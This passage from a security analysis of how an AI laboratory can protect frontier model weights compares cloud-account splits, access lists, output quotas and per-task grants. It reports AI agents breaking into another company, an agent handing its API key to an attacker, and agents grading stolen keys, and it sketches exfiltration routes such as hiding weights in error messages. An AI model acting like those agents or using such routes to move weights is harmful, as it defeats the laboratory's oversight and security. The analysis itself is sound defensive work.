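3. When the run ends, someone copies the checkpoints worth keeping to a lasting store and deletes the rest, including any old versions that the bucket keeps. They also remove permissions in other accounts that refer to this one.
4. The platform team closes the account.

If the laboratory skipped the third stage, its closed accounts could still contain model weights. AWS says that customers don't need to delete anything before closing an account. It keeps the contents for 90 days in case the customer reopens the account, and then deletes nearly everything. At 160 closures a year, the laboratory would have about 39 closed accounts waiting for final deletion at any time (160 × 90 ÷ 365). If a quarter of the runs started from the frontier model and nobody emptied their accounts, about ten of the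 39 would still contain a copy of it.

Nobody can read those copies while the accounts are closed. To get them back, the customer has to pay any outstanding bill and ask AWS support to reopen the account. Reopening an account also restores any access other accounts had to it. An intruder would have to get past AWS's support process, which is harder than using a stolen session. Deleting the files before closing the accounts removes the risk.

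AWS never reuses the ID of a permanently closed account, so if the laboratory forgets to remove a permission that names one, no later customer can receive that ID and use the permission. The closed account's email address can't be used for another AWS account either, unless the laboratory changes it before closing the account, so the platform team needs a supply of addresses.

A closed account also counts toward the organization's account limit until AWS permanently closes it. AWS says customers can avoid this by removing the account from the organization before closing it. Removing an account that still contains weights would be a bad idea, because the organization's guardrail policies would stop applying to it.

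The limit on closing accounts shouldn't cause trouble. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, a customer can close 250 accounts or 20% of its accounts in 30 days, whichever is higher, up to 1,000. The laboratory would close about 13. An older version of AWS's closing instructions gave a limit of 10%, with a minimum of ten accounts, which would have been too low.

Google Cloud has a shorter recovery period. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, a project becomes unusable as soon as someone shuts it down, and Google permanently deletes it after 30 days. Until then, a project owner can restore it without asking Google's support staff, so an intruder who steals an owner's credential might be able to bring back a closed run and its checkpoints. The files may be lost sooner, because Cloud Storage may delete a bucket's files after seven days, or immediately if the bucket has no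 "soft delete" protection, which keeps deleted files temporarily. Google never reuses a project's ID, and tells customers who want to keep an ID to empty the project instead of shutting it down.

Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* says that canceling a subscription stops its machines but leaves its storage read-only, and that Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days before permanently deleting the data. A thief may still be able to copy the weights from read-only storage.

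The customer can delete the subscription sooner, starting seven days after canceling it. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, an owner of a subscription bought through the company's sales staff or partners must first delete all the resources and then complete the final step by hand in the web portal, because there is no public API for it. Doing this 160 times a year would be tedious, so the laboratory could let the subscriptions expire after 90 days, as long as it has already deleted the checkpoints.

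### Reusing accounts from a pool

A laboratory can avoid most of this opening and closing by keeping a pool of accounts and lending them out. AWS offers a tool for this called Innovation Sandbox, which the University of East London uses to manage more than 330 accounts for students and staff to experiment in. *Lease Lifecycle* (2026), by the British government team co-cddo, describes the same kind of lending, with automatic clean-up at the end of each lease.

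AWS's *Account lifecycle* describes how the tool lends accounts from a pool. An administrator adds an account to the pool, and the tool deletes anything left in it from earlier use. When someone approves a user's request, the tool gives the user access and starts tracking time and spending. If the user passes a set limit, the tool can freeze the account, which removes the user's access and lets an administrator inspect the contents. At the end of the loan, the tool deletes everything the user created and returns the account to the pool. If the deletion fails, the tool quarantines the account until an administrator fixes the problem. An administrator can take an account out of the pool to keep the work in it.

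The closest practice to an account per training run is in software testing, where an open-source program called Boskos lends cloud accounts to automated tests. According to the documentation in borg-land's *boskos*, a test takes a free account and marks it as "dirty" when it finishes. A component called Janitor then cleans the account and makes it available again, while another called Reaper reclaims accounts from tests that stopped without returning them. Kubernetes developers, who maintain a widely used system for running programs on many machines, borrow Google Cloud projects from Boskos for their tests. HyperShift, a related project, describes a pool with accounts on all three clouds.

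These examples show that lending accounts for short jobs is practical, but an incomplete clean-up is more serious after a training run. The owner probably pays for an unused machine if the clean-up after a software test misses something, whereas a checkpoint missed after a frontier run gives the next borrower a complete model. Automatic deletion could also destroy a run's only checkpoints if the run takes longer than expected and the loan expires. For training, the laboratory should have the tool freeze the account at the deadline and let a person decide what to delete.

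Reusing accounts also creates a problem that closing them permanently avoids, because a pooled account keeps the same ID from one borrower to the next. If a policy in the account that holds the frontier checkpoints gives the whole borrowed account access for one run, the people on the next run will have access too. Emptying the borrowed account doesn't remove that permission, which is stored in the checkpoint account, so the laboratory would have to remove such permissions there after every loan.

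A pool is therefore reasonable for small experiments that never touch a valuable checkpoint. For a run that starts from the frontier model, it is safer for the laboratory to open a new account, then empty and close it afterwards.

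## The case for isolating the weights and leaving other work in shared accounts

Giving each team, model or run its own account mostly separates files that few thieves want. A laboratory can instead separate files by value. It keeps its most valuable weights, those of the frontier model, in a weights account that holds very little else, and leaves other work in a few ordinary shared accounts.

The invented laboratory would then have four accounts: research, evaluation, production and weights. Suppose that five people can copy files out of the weights account, and that the seven older models stay in research. With the same 1% yearly chance of theft per credential, the expected loss is

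0.87 × 70 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 66 points a year,

compared with 79 when 20 people could read the frontier bucket. A bucket policy that named the same five people would give the same figure, but, as before, a permissions mistake in the research account could undo it.

Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the older models. Moving them into the weights account would reduce the total to about 8 points, but researchers would then have no large model to open and change freely. RAND's 2024 study covers only models whose weights are critical to secure, and according to the study, there is no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public. A laboratory has to decide how important it is to secure its older models. The seven are worth 10 points each, or 70 together, which is a lot to leave outside the weights account.

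### RAND's advice on copies and access

RAND describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

At level 2, RAND already considers it critical to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, because many other protections depend on this. Researchers may copy weights to another server, but the same rules apply to the copy. The laboratory must block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly.

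Level 3 is stricter and keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, which can include separate copies for training, research and production. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. RAND would let 20 people make copies, 50 work directly on the weights in an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out. Nobody would have permanent access.

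If everyone in a group could copy the files, the expected loss from the hypothetical laboratory's frontier model would be 18 points a year for 20 people, 39 for 50 and 63 for 100. Giving 100 people access is therefore reasonable only if the limit on output works.

RAND got its numbers by consulting experts, who disagreed about them. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease the conflict, because people who work through a narrow interface don't need to read the weight files.

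### How finer splits multiply copies

RAND points out that a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure copy, however well the laboratory protects the others. This is a problem for the team and run accounts described above, which could leave the frontier model in three or ten places.

Suppose each account with a copy has a 2% chance a year of letting an intruder in through something other than a researcher's credential, such as a public bucket or a flawed program. If these chances are independent, the expected loss is 2 points with one account, 6 with three and 18 with ten. A mistake in a set-up template shared by all ten accounts would make the chances less independent and the total lower. But the chance is probably higher than 2% for a copy that nobody is watching.

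Separate accounts don't each need their own copy of the weights. A training job in a run's account can load its starting checkpoint from the weights account and save new checkpoints back there. But the job has access to the weights while it runs, so the run's account needs protection as strong as the weights account's.

The production copy of a released model needs the same protection, so once the hypothetical laboratory released its frontier model, it would need a second strict account used only for the service that runs the model.

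### Working on a model without reading its files

At level 3, RAND would deny direct read access even to people who are authorized to work with the weights. It offers three alternatives:

- Researchers use functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary queries, the function takes text and returns the model's output. For some kinds of training, one function runs the model and returns the results of its last layer, and another passes corrections back through it.
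- Researchers run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device can enter or leave.

The functions in the first option need careful review. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request. A thief could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

A researcher at the invented laboratory who wants to fine-tune the frontier model might combine the first two options:

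1. She writes the training code in the research account and tests it on an older model.
2. She submits a job that names the code, the data and the starting checkpoint. Her role can call the job service but has no permission to read the weights bucket.
3. The service starts the job inside the weights account, where the job loads the checkpoint and saves new ones.
4. She receives scores, error messages and a record of how training went through the limited channel.
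5. She sends questions to the new model through a service that returns only text.

Her code still runs where it can read the weights, so an intruder who changes the code could try to send the weights to an outside server or hide them in error messages. The laboratory therefore has to block outbound connections, limit the size of the results, and protect the job service, which becomes a new target.

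The size limit can be very effective because weights are large. If the frontier model takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at 16 bits per weight, a thief who took only 4 bits per weight would have to copy 250 gigabytes (GB). RAND advises laboratories to assume a thief would do this, since the smaller model still works fairly well. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a server, copying 250 GB would take about 71 years.

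RAND also gives the example of a monthly quota of 1 GB for each researcher, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker would need about 21 years to copy the model through one stolen account, but only five months through all 50. If a quarter of the weights were enough to be dangerous, which RAND considers possible for some designs, copying them through all 50 accounts would take about five weeks. RAND elsewhere suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the weights' size per year. For this model that is 10 GB, less than one researcher's yearly quota of 12 GB, so a laboratory should set the total first and then divide it among researchers.

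A quota as small as RAND's would hinder some research. If each token (a word or part of one) produces 10,000 two-byte numbers at one layer of the model, a researcher studying those numbers could export the results for about 50,000 tokens a month, roughly the length of a short novel. Researchers running larger studies would have to analyze the data inside the weights account and export only a summary. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for studying the inside of models fits none of its three options, because it needs full access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits in general were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

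Researchers could do much of this work on the older models, which is a good reason to leave those models in the shared account. Researchers would still have to check whether their findings hold for the frontier model.

### The live training cluster

A tightly restricted account for stored checkpoints can't protect weights that are also in use elsewhere. Training loads the weights into GPU memory and updates them at every step. Encrypting the stored files doesn't protect the copy in memory, because the job has to decrypt the files to use them. Anyone who controls the machines may be able to read the memory or change the job to save an extra copy.

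The live frontier cluster therefore has to sit inside the boundary, along with every evaluation and fine-tuning job that loads the frontier model. If 10 of the 40 active runs started from this model, as assumed earlier, all 10 belong inside. The weights account would have few people and few programs, but it could easily contain most of the laboratory's GPUs.

RAND's level 3 requires more than a separate account. Machines that store weights must not run less secure applications or serve the cloud provider's other customers. RAND also recommends a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, over standard AWS.

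Confidential computing could protect the weights while they are in use. It keeps data encrypted in memory and uses hardware to control which software can work with it, so even the machine's administrator can't read the data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for production. Confidential computing wouldn't stop an approved training job from saving the weights in the wrong place, so the laboratory would still need to control the job's code and network connections.

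### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have described tighter controls on access and outbound traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security effort that began in April 2026. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission held all the time rather than granted for one task. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

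OpenAI tightened its controls on one model, Astra, after concluding that it might be capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, along with restricted network access. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

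Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company now required its strictest safeguards for any work involving Astra or its cyber models. OpenAI had designed its network controls so that taking over one workload or supporting service would not be enough to give an intruder unauthorized access to the internet or other internal networks. It had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges.

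OpenAI reported that these changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large training run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes encryption of stored weights and approval by several people, according to a summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

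OpenAI's approach to Astra is close to the one described here, since the strictest rules apply to the most capable model, including during training and evaluation. But OpenAI was responding to more than the risk of theft. Its own AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and blocking outbound traffic helps to contain a model as well as a thief. In these posts, neither company says how many people can read its weights or describes its cloud accounts. The posts support restricting access to the most valuable models, but they don't show how many accounts that takes.

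### Training methods need different boundaries

A separate account for the weights does little to protect the methods a laboratory uses to train its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods, which it calls algorithmic insights. Unlike weights, which are files that a laboratory can keep on a few servers, insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so nobody can put all of them behind one boundary.

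In one invented example, a company called FrontierOrg has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, asks how the method depends on the data. A colleague pastes a full description of the method into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. A thief who gets into any one of those employees' accounts can now steal the method without access to the weights.

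Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing insights into compartments, so that a thief who breaks into one gets only part of what the company knows. At their third level of security, the company formally classifies information by sensitivity and keeps a list of who may access each compartment. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys, kept in a separate key-management account where feasible, and high-sensitivity compartments share as few databases and services as possible.

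This is again a reason for finer splits, but for code and documents instead of weights. A laboratory doesn't have to protect both equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, with level 2 requiring only that teams share sensitive research on a need-to-know basis. That combination would fit a strict weights account beside a shared research account. However, it would leave valuable training code in the shared account, and the figures for the invented laboratory don't include that code because they count only models.

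### Sorting data by sensitivity at METR

The whole approach depends on people putting files on the correct side of the boundary. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has published both a scheme for sorting its data and an account of what happened when it misplaced some. Its most valuable assets include access to unreleased models and the outputs of those models. METR (2026) sorts its information into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

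| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that anyone can read | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys for private models, for hidden reasoning, or for models without their usual safeguards |
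| Highly sensitive information | Details of model designs, training, release dates or internal incidents | None listed |

METR keeps the last two categories behind strict barriers and tries to make the first two easy to work with. A METR key stolen in March 2026 belonged to the generic category and gave access only to public models.

METR also divides the sensitive material further. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can query it and see its outputs. A laboratory could do the same inside a weights account, with separate roles for people who work on different models.

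In May 2026, METR discovered that it had missorted some data. Its public website for viewing transcripts could query a database, and a bug let outsiders bypass the restriction to public data. The database was supposed to contain nothing more sensitive than the generic category, but someone had accidentally included outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

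METR had already taken the service down once while responding to the attackers' wider campaign, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It now keeps its public applications in an environment isolated from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. This addresses the bug, but it wouldn't protect sensitive outputs that someone mislabeled as public and copied into that environment.

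The invented laboratory could make the same kind of mistake with a checkpoint. Suppose 40 of its 160 yearly runs start from the frontier model, and each has a 2% chance of leaving a late checkpoint in the shared research account. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Anyone with one of the 200 researchers' credentials could then reach the frontier model, however strict the controls on the weights account were.

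A safer default is to treat everything a job produces after loading the frontier model as being as sensitive as the model itself, until someone has checked it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a technical version of this for their fourth level, in which the operating system marks any file derived from a sensitive one and stops programs from writing it to unapproved places. The laboratory should also search its shared accounts for stray checkpoints, as RAND advises. If it finds and deletes a copy after one month, the expected loss from that copy is about 15 points, compared with 87 if the copy stays for a year.

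## What one stolen researcher credential reaches

Suppose malware on a researcher's laptop copies her open session at the invented laboratory. The thief can now do whatever she could do without signing in again. On AWS, finding out what that includes takes four steps:

1. The thief opens the laboratory's sign-on page, which lists the accounts she can enter and the roles she can take on in each.
2. The thief takes on the roles one by one, and AWS issues temporary credentials for each.
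3. From each role, the thief tries any trust links that lead to roles in other accounts.
4. The thief lists the buckets that each role can see and copies whatever looks like a checkpoint.

A short script can do the first three steps in minutes, so having more accounts hardly slows the thief down. The thief can reach every model the researcher's roles can read, however many accounts hold them.

A thief sometimes gets less than the researcher's whole session. If the researcher pasted one role's temporary credentials into a notebook, a thief who steals them can use only that role and any others it can assume. Splitting the accounts then helps even if the researcher has access to all of them. It helps less on Google Cloud and Azure, where a researcher's permissions in every account attach to one login and a stolen token usually grants all those permissions.

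### Following the session through each split

The table gives the blast radius of a whole stolen session in points. As before, the frontier model is worth 100 points and each of the seven older models is worth 10.

| Split | Researcher with no access to the frontier weights | Researcher who can read the frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| One open account | No such researcher | 170 |
| Account per environment, with a policy on the frontier bucket | 70 | 170 |
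| Account per team | 10, or 0 if the team has no model | 100 |
| Account per model | 10 for each older model she works on | 100, plus 10 for each older model she works on |
| Account per run | Close to 0 for a small experiment | 100 |
| Weights account, with older models in research | 70 | 170 |

Splitting accounts by team, model or run helps most when the stolen credential belongs to a researcher who works on one older model or on small experiments. In every row, though, a thief who steals the session of someone who can read the frontier model's weights gets those weights. The splits can only reduce the number of people with that access.

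### Standing access to every account

A research engineer who helps all ten teams when their training jobs fail might need a role in each team's research account. A thief who steals her session can reach all eight models, or 170 points, the same as in a single open account. If the laboratory gives ten engineers this standing access, the frontier team's account has 30 readers instead of 20, and the yearly chance that a thief compromises at least one of them rises from 18% to 26%.

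Standing access also builds up by accident. A researcher changes teams and keeps her old role, or joins a group for one project and stays in it for years. Parisel's score for each person accounts for this by including the permissions they inherit from every group. A laboratory that checks only roles assigned directly to people will miss some of what a stolen session can reach.

Some evidence suggests that access can outlast the need for it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a study of 1,002 cases of malicious insiders, drawn from American legal documents. Insiders took data in 909 cases, and in 255 of those (28%) they took some or all of it after leaving the job. Some had changed the access settings while still employed so that they could get in later. Cases that reach the courts aren't a random sample, and people who leave a company differ from people who move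 between teams. Still, if companies often fail to remove access for former staff, they probably fail more often for staff who have only changed projects.

### The chance of losing the frontier weights

We can now compare the splits by the number of people who can read the frontier weights. With the same independent 1% yearly chance of compromise per person, the chance that a thief compromises at least one of *n* readers is

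1 − 0.99^*n*.

The numbers of readers below are assumptions. The 1% rate is also a guess, so the table includes rates of 0.1% and 5%.

| Split | Readers | 0.1% per person | 1% per person | 5% per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open account | 200 | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Model account used by several teams | 40 | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| Team account used by one team | 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Run account | 15 | 1.5% | 14% | 54% |
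| Weights account | 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |

The figure for a team account rises from 18% to 33% if the laboratory gives a second team of 20 access. The 14% for a run account assumes that nobody outside the run can read its checkpoints or the checkpoint the run started from.

As before, one large account with correct permissions gives the same figures. By this measure, a laboratory with 24 model accounts that lets 40 people into the frontier model's account is worse off than one that keeps everything in a single account with a correct list of 15 readers.

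Cutting the list of readers reduces a laboratory's risk by a larger factor when the rate of compromise is lower. Going from 200 readers to five reduces the chance that at least one is compromised by a factor of about 36 at the 0.1% rate, 18 at the 1% rate and only four at the 5% rate. At the 5% rate, even five readers leave too much risk, and the laboratory would do better to make each person harder to compromise.

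The result also depends on the assumption that researchers are compromised independently. One poisoned software package could compromise dozens of them on the same day. In the extreme case, where an attack compromises either everybody or nobody, shortening the list of readers doesn't help, because the chance of a stolen credential is 1% whether the weights have five readers or 200.

If attackers learn who the five readers are and their extra effort raises each reader's chance of compromise to 5%, the chance that at least one is compromised is 23%, which is higher than for 20 readers at the ordinary 1% each. Some attackers do target individuals. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports figures from the security company CrowdStrike on "vishing", in which a caller poses as IT support and talks an employee into giving up a login. Intrusions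 linked to vishing rose by 134% between 2024 and 2025, and the first half of 2026 had twice as many as the previous six months. A laboratory with very few readers should therefore give them its strongest protection, such as the physical login keys that Google Cloud recommends, and avoid advertising who they are.

### When the permissions are wrong

A bucket policy protects weights as well as a separate account does only while the permissions are correct. Parisel treats everything in an Azure subscription as one unit, because access to one database usually exposes the same data as access to the whole subscription. That is a fair description of an account in which any intruder can become an administrator, but it is too pessimistic for a laboratory with a working policy on the bucket that holds its frontier weights.

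CrowdStrike described an intruder who got past a permission of this kind in May 2026. According to Business Standard (2026), the intruder had a long-term access key for one cloud identity and tried to use the victim's AI models, but the identity's permissions blocked the first attempt. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials, gained higher permissions, and sent nearly 200,000 requests to the models within two minutes.

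The number of readers on the list is therefore only the starting point. If somebody has made a serious mistake with permissions, the number that matters is how many people have any role in the account at all. Suppose that five people are supposed to read the frontier weights, and that there is a one-in-four chance of a mistake that lets everyone in the account read them. In the research account, the mistake raises the number of readers from five to 200:

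0.75 × 4.9% + 0.25 × 86.6% ≈ 25%.

In a weights account with the same five readers and ten more people who keep it running, the same mistake raises the number only to 15:

0.75 × 4.9% + 0.25 × 14.0% ≈ 7%.

The account boundary explains the difference between 25% and 7%. The boundary limits how much damage a mistake can do, but doesn't make a mistake less likely. The benefit would shrink if the laboratory gave many people minor roles in the weights account, perhaps to look at logs or costs, because a mistake could let any of them read the weights. It would disappear if the mistake were in a grant or trust link that gives access from outside the account.

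### Stolen cloud credentials in 2026

Credential theft is common enough that it is worth working out what one stolen credential reaches. Google Cloud reports that intruders got in through identity problems in 83% of the incidents involving major cloud and online software services that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in the second half of 2025. That figure covers much more than stolen passwords. Stolen credentials accounted for 21% of the cases, voice phishing for 17%, email phishing for 12%, and compromised relationships with outside companies for another 21%.

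On Google Cloud itself, however, the same report found that weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% of break-ins in the first half of 2025 to 27.2% in the second, while flaws in other companies' software rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. Google suggests that its stricter defaults may have pushed attackers towards software flaws, though it has an obvious interest in that explanation. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that protects only its researchers' logins will fail to stop a large share of attacks.

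These figures are shares of known break-ins. Turning them into the yearly chance that a given employee loses a credential would require knowing how many employees had no break-in, so the 1% in the calculation remains a guess.

Many of the thieves want free use of AI models. "LLMJacking" means running AI models at somebody else's expense, often to resell the access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* explains that attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a program's key, an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub or an active session token. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million before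 the victims shut the attackers out.

In several of these incidents, the victim had switched off its cloud provider's AI services, and the intruders used the stolen keys to switch them on. An unused service in a forgotten account is therefore a risk if the account's roles can activate it. A laboratory with many small accounts has more of these risks, but it can use one guardrail policy to block unneeded services in every account.

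Attackers have also begun to sort stolen credentials by how much they can reach. Amazon studied a campaign in October and November 2026 in which AI agents collected keys from exposed AI applications. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators told the agents to check whether each key worked and grade it by what it could reach. A thief who does this would quickly notice that a credential from one of 200 researchers opened the frontier model.

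This evidence mostly concerns the theft of computing services, and a thief who runs a model through a stolen key doesn't get its weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) did warn that attacks increasingly target proprietary AI models and source code, according to AzerNEWS's *Google*. But the figures above don't show how often thieves try to steal weights or how often they succeed.

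### Short sessions

A short session helps when a thief copies a credential and uses it later. Google Cloud's report describes an intruder who entered a victim's systems in late 2025 with AWS access keys that had probably leaked in 2022, during a break-in at a password-management company. If the keys had been temporary credentials, they would have expired years earlier.

Short sessions do much less against a thief who acts at once. Help Net Security reports that CrowdStrike saw one group go from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Model weights take longer to copy than most data because the files are so large, but at 10 gigabits a second, copying the frontier model's 1 TB still takes only about 13 minutes, well within a one-hour session. At 1 gigabit a second it takes over two hours, so the session would expire partway through unless the thief could renew it.

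An intruder who controls the researcher's laptop can renew a stolen credential by waiting for her to sign in again. Google Cloud's account of a 2025 cryptocurrency theft, which it attributes with moderate confidence to North Korea, shows how an intruder with this kind of access can get around an expiry time. A developer downloaded a file that seemed to belong to an open-source project and moved it from a personal device to a work computer. Malicious code in the file gave the intruders control of that computer, and they probably used the developer's open sessions to enter the company's cloud. They then set the company's software-delivery system to write its access tokens into logs. They took a powerful token and used it to install a backdoor, so the token's expiry did not shut them out. They eventually stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

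Intruders can also use a short session to create a longer-lasting credential. Help Net Security reports that some attackers in the LLMJacking cases set up new accounts for themselves, including one disguised as a tool for reducing bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on another attacker, who kept creating and deleting short-lived identities to get around usage limits. A laboratory that shortens its sessions should also stop researchers' roles from creating keys and identities, or the thief's access may outlast the stolen session.

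### Access granted per task

With per-task access, a researcher normally has no role in the weights account. When she needs to read a checkpoint, she requests access, somebody approves it, and it expires after a few hours.

If each of 20 readers needs the frontier weights for eight hours once a month, each has access for about 1.1% of the year. If a thief can use a stolen credential only at the moment of theft, the chance that at least one theft exposes the weights falls from 18% to about 0.2%.

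That is too optimistic, because an intruder can wait for the next grant. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median "dwell time", the period an intruder spends in a victim's systems before detection, at 14 days, up from 11. If every intruder stays for 14 days, a break-in exposes the weights when it happens during one of the eight-hour grants or in the 14 days before it. These periods cover 12 × 14⅓ = 172 days, or 47% of the year. Each reader's effective yearly chance of exposing the weights is then 0.47%, and the total for 20 readers is

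1 − 0.9953^20 ≈ 9%.

Per-task access thus halves the risk from this patient intruder, rather than nearly eliminating it as in the simpler calculation. If the readers need the weights every two weeks, the access periods cover the whole year and the risk returns to 18%. The method works best for people who rarely need the weights, such as the engineer who helps all ten teams, and does little for someone who works with them every day.

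An intruder with the researcher's session may not have to wait, because they can probably use it to request access. The protection then depends on how carefully the approver checks the request. Calling the researcher to ask what she is working on could expose the theft, but an approver who accepts every request from a familiar name adds no protection. Attackers are used to getting past such checks. Google Cloud describes a group that impersonated employees and persuaded IT help desks to reset their passwords and login protections. Google Cloud recommends that help desks verify people by video or ask a second manager, which would also suit requests for the frontier weights.

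### AI agents with a researcher's permissions

Researchers increasingly leave work to AI agents, programs that use a model to write code, run it and decide what to do next. An agent that runs under a researcher's role has the same permissions as the researcher. If she can read the frontier weights, so can the agent and anyone who gains control of it.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attack on an online software company. The attacker hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer accepted the recommendation, the attacker used the developer's session to install a program that steals credentials. The attacker then collected GitHub tokens and spread a self-copying worm through about 100 internal code repositories. The worm stole more credentials and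 the source code of the company's products.

Agents can also add ways to reach the weights without adding anyone to the list of readers. If each of the 20 readers runs two agents on separate machines under the reader's own role, and each machine adds its own 1% yearly chance of compromise, the weights can be lost in 60 ways instead of 20. The laboratory's total yearly chance of losing them then rises from 18% to 45%.

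The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own role with only the permissions its task needs. An agent that graphs a run's progress, for example, needs access to the run's logs but not its checkpoints. Separate roles work equally well in one account or in 30. They also let the laboratory see in its access logs whether a request came from the researcher or from one of her agents.

### METR's stolen key

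METR's March 2026 incident also involved agents, though the researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials. METR says the researcher ran the agents on a personal machine rented from AWS and deliberately put the application that controlled them on the internet, behind a Google login. The application, much of it written by an AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login. For several days, anyone who found the site could use it.

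METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered websites for names connected with AI. The attacker then asked an agent for its key to the model provider's service, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added a login key to the machine to get back in later. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model developer had given METR for free.

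METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use large amounts of model output, and its staff were used to meaningless error messages about reaching usage limits. An internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it got no bill to alert it, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

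Limited access did contain the damage. The researcher had no access to anything sensitive, and the key gave access only to public models. METR revoked all of the researcher's access, examined and wiped the laptop, and replaced every credential on it. Neither METR nor its outside security consultants found any compromise beyond the one key. If the researcher had kept a key to unreleased models on the same machine, the attacker could have asked the agent for that one too.

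The machine belonged to the researcher, so no arrangement of METR's cloud accounts would have revealed it. METR's guardrail policies couldn't apply to it, and METR's logs couldn't record what happened on it. The attacker also didn't need to enter a METR account to use the key, because the model provider accepted it from anywhere. METR responded with rules about keeping its credentials and data on outside machines, a security review for any application that researchers make public, and spending alerts where possible. It has since shortened the life of its credentials and narrowed various permissions.

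A similar delay would be much worse for a laboratory whose lost credential could read model weights. The thief who took METR's key had to keep using it, so METR had three weeks of unusual activity to notice. Weights need to be copied only once, and spending alerts are unlikely to catch a single large download in time.

Keys can also leak from a company that stores them for its customers. In October 2026, an intruder broke into Railway, which runs applications for other companies, and searched its customers' stored settings for AI provider keys. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* puts the resulting unauthorized use at about $740,000. However well the customers had divided their own cloud accounts, it would not have protected the keys stored with Railway.

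If the stolen credential belongs to a cloud role instead of an outside service, the laboratory can also require that requests to read the weights come from its own networks. The credential then won't work from the thief's own computer, so the thief has to use a machine inside the laboratory's network, where the laboratory can at least monitor the activity.

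## What one compromised service reaches

Even if a laboratory lets only five people read its frontier weights, dozens of programs may still have access to them. Some of these are shared services, used by many accounts at once, such as the scheduler that starts jobs or the mirror that supplies software packages. An intruder who takes over a shared service may not need a researcher's credential to reach the weights.

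Account boundaries keep out identities that have no business in an account, but every account lets a shared service in on purpose. The service can connect accounts in several ways:

- It may hold permissions in them. A backup system has to read the files it copies, and a scheduler needs a role that can start jobs.
- It may issue credentials that they accept. An access broker gives staff temporary credentials for each account, and an intruder who controls the broker can issue the same credentials.
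- It may supply code that they run. If a training job installs packages from a mirror, whoever controls the mirror can put their own code inside the job.
- It may carry their network traffic. A proxy with internet access gives a thief who is already inside an account a way to send files out.

Someone reviewing every role and bucket policy can miss a package mirror, because it may have no permissions in any account. But if an intruder alters a package on the mirror, a job that installs it and can read the weights will run the intruder's code with the same access. AWS's rule that both accounts must approve a cross-account request doesn't help when the job reads a bucket in its own account.

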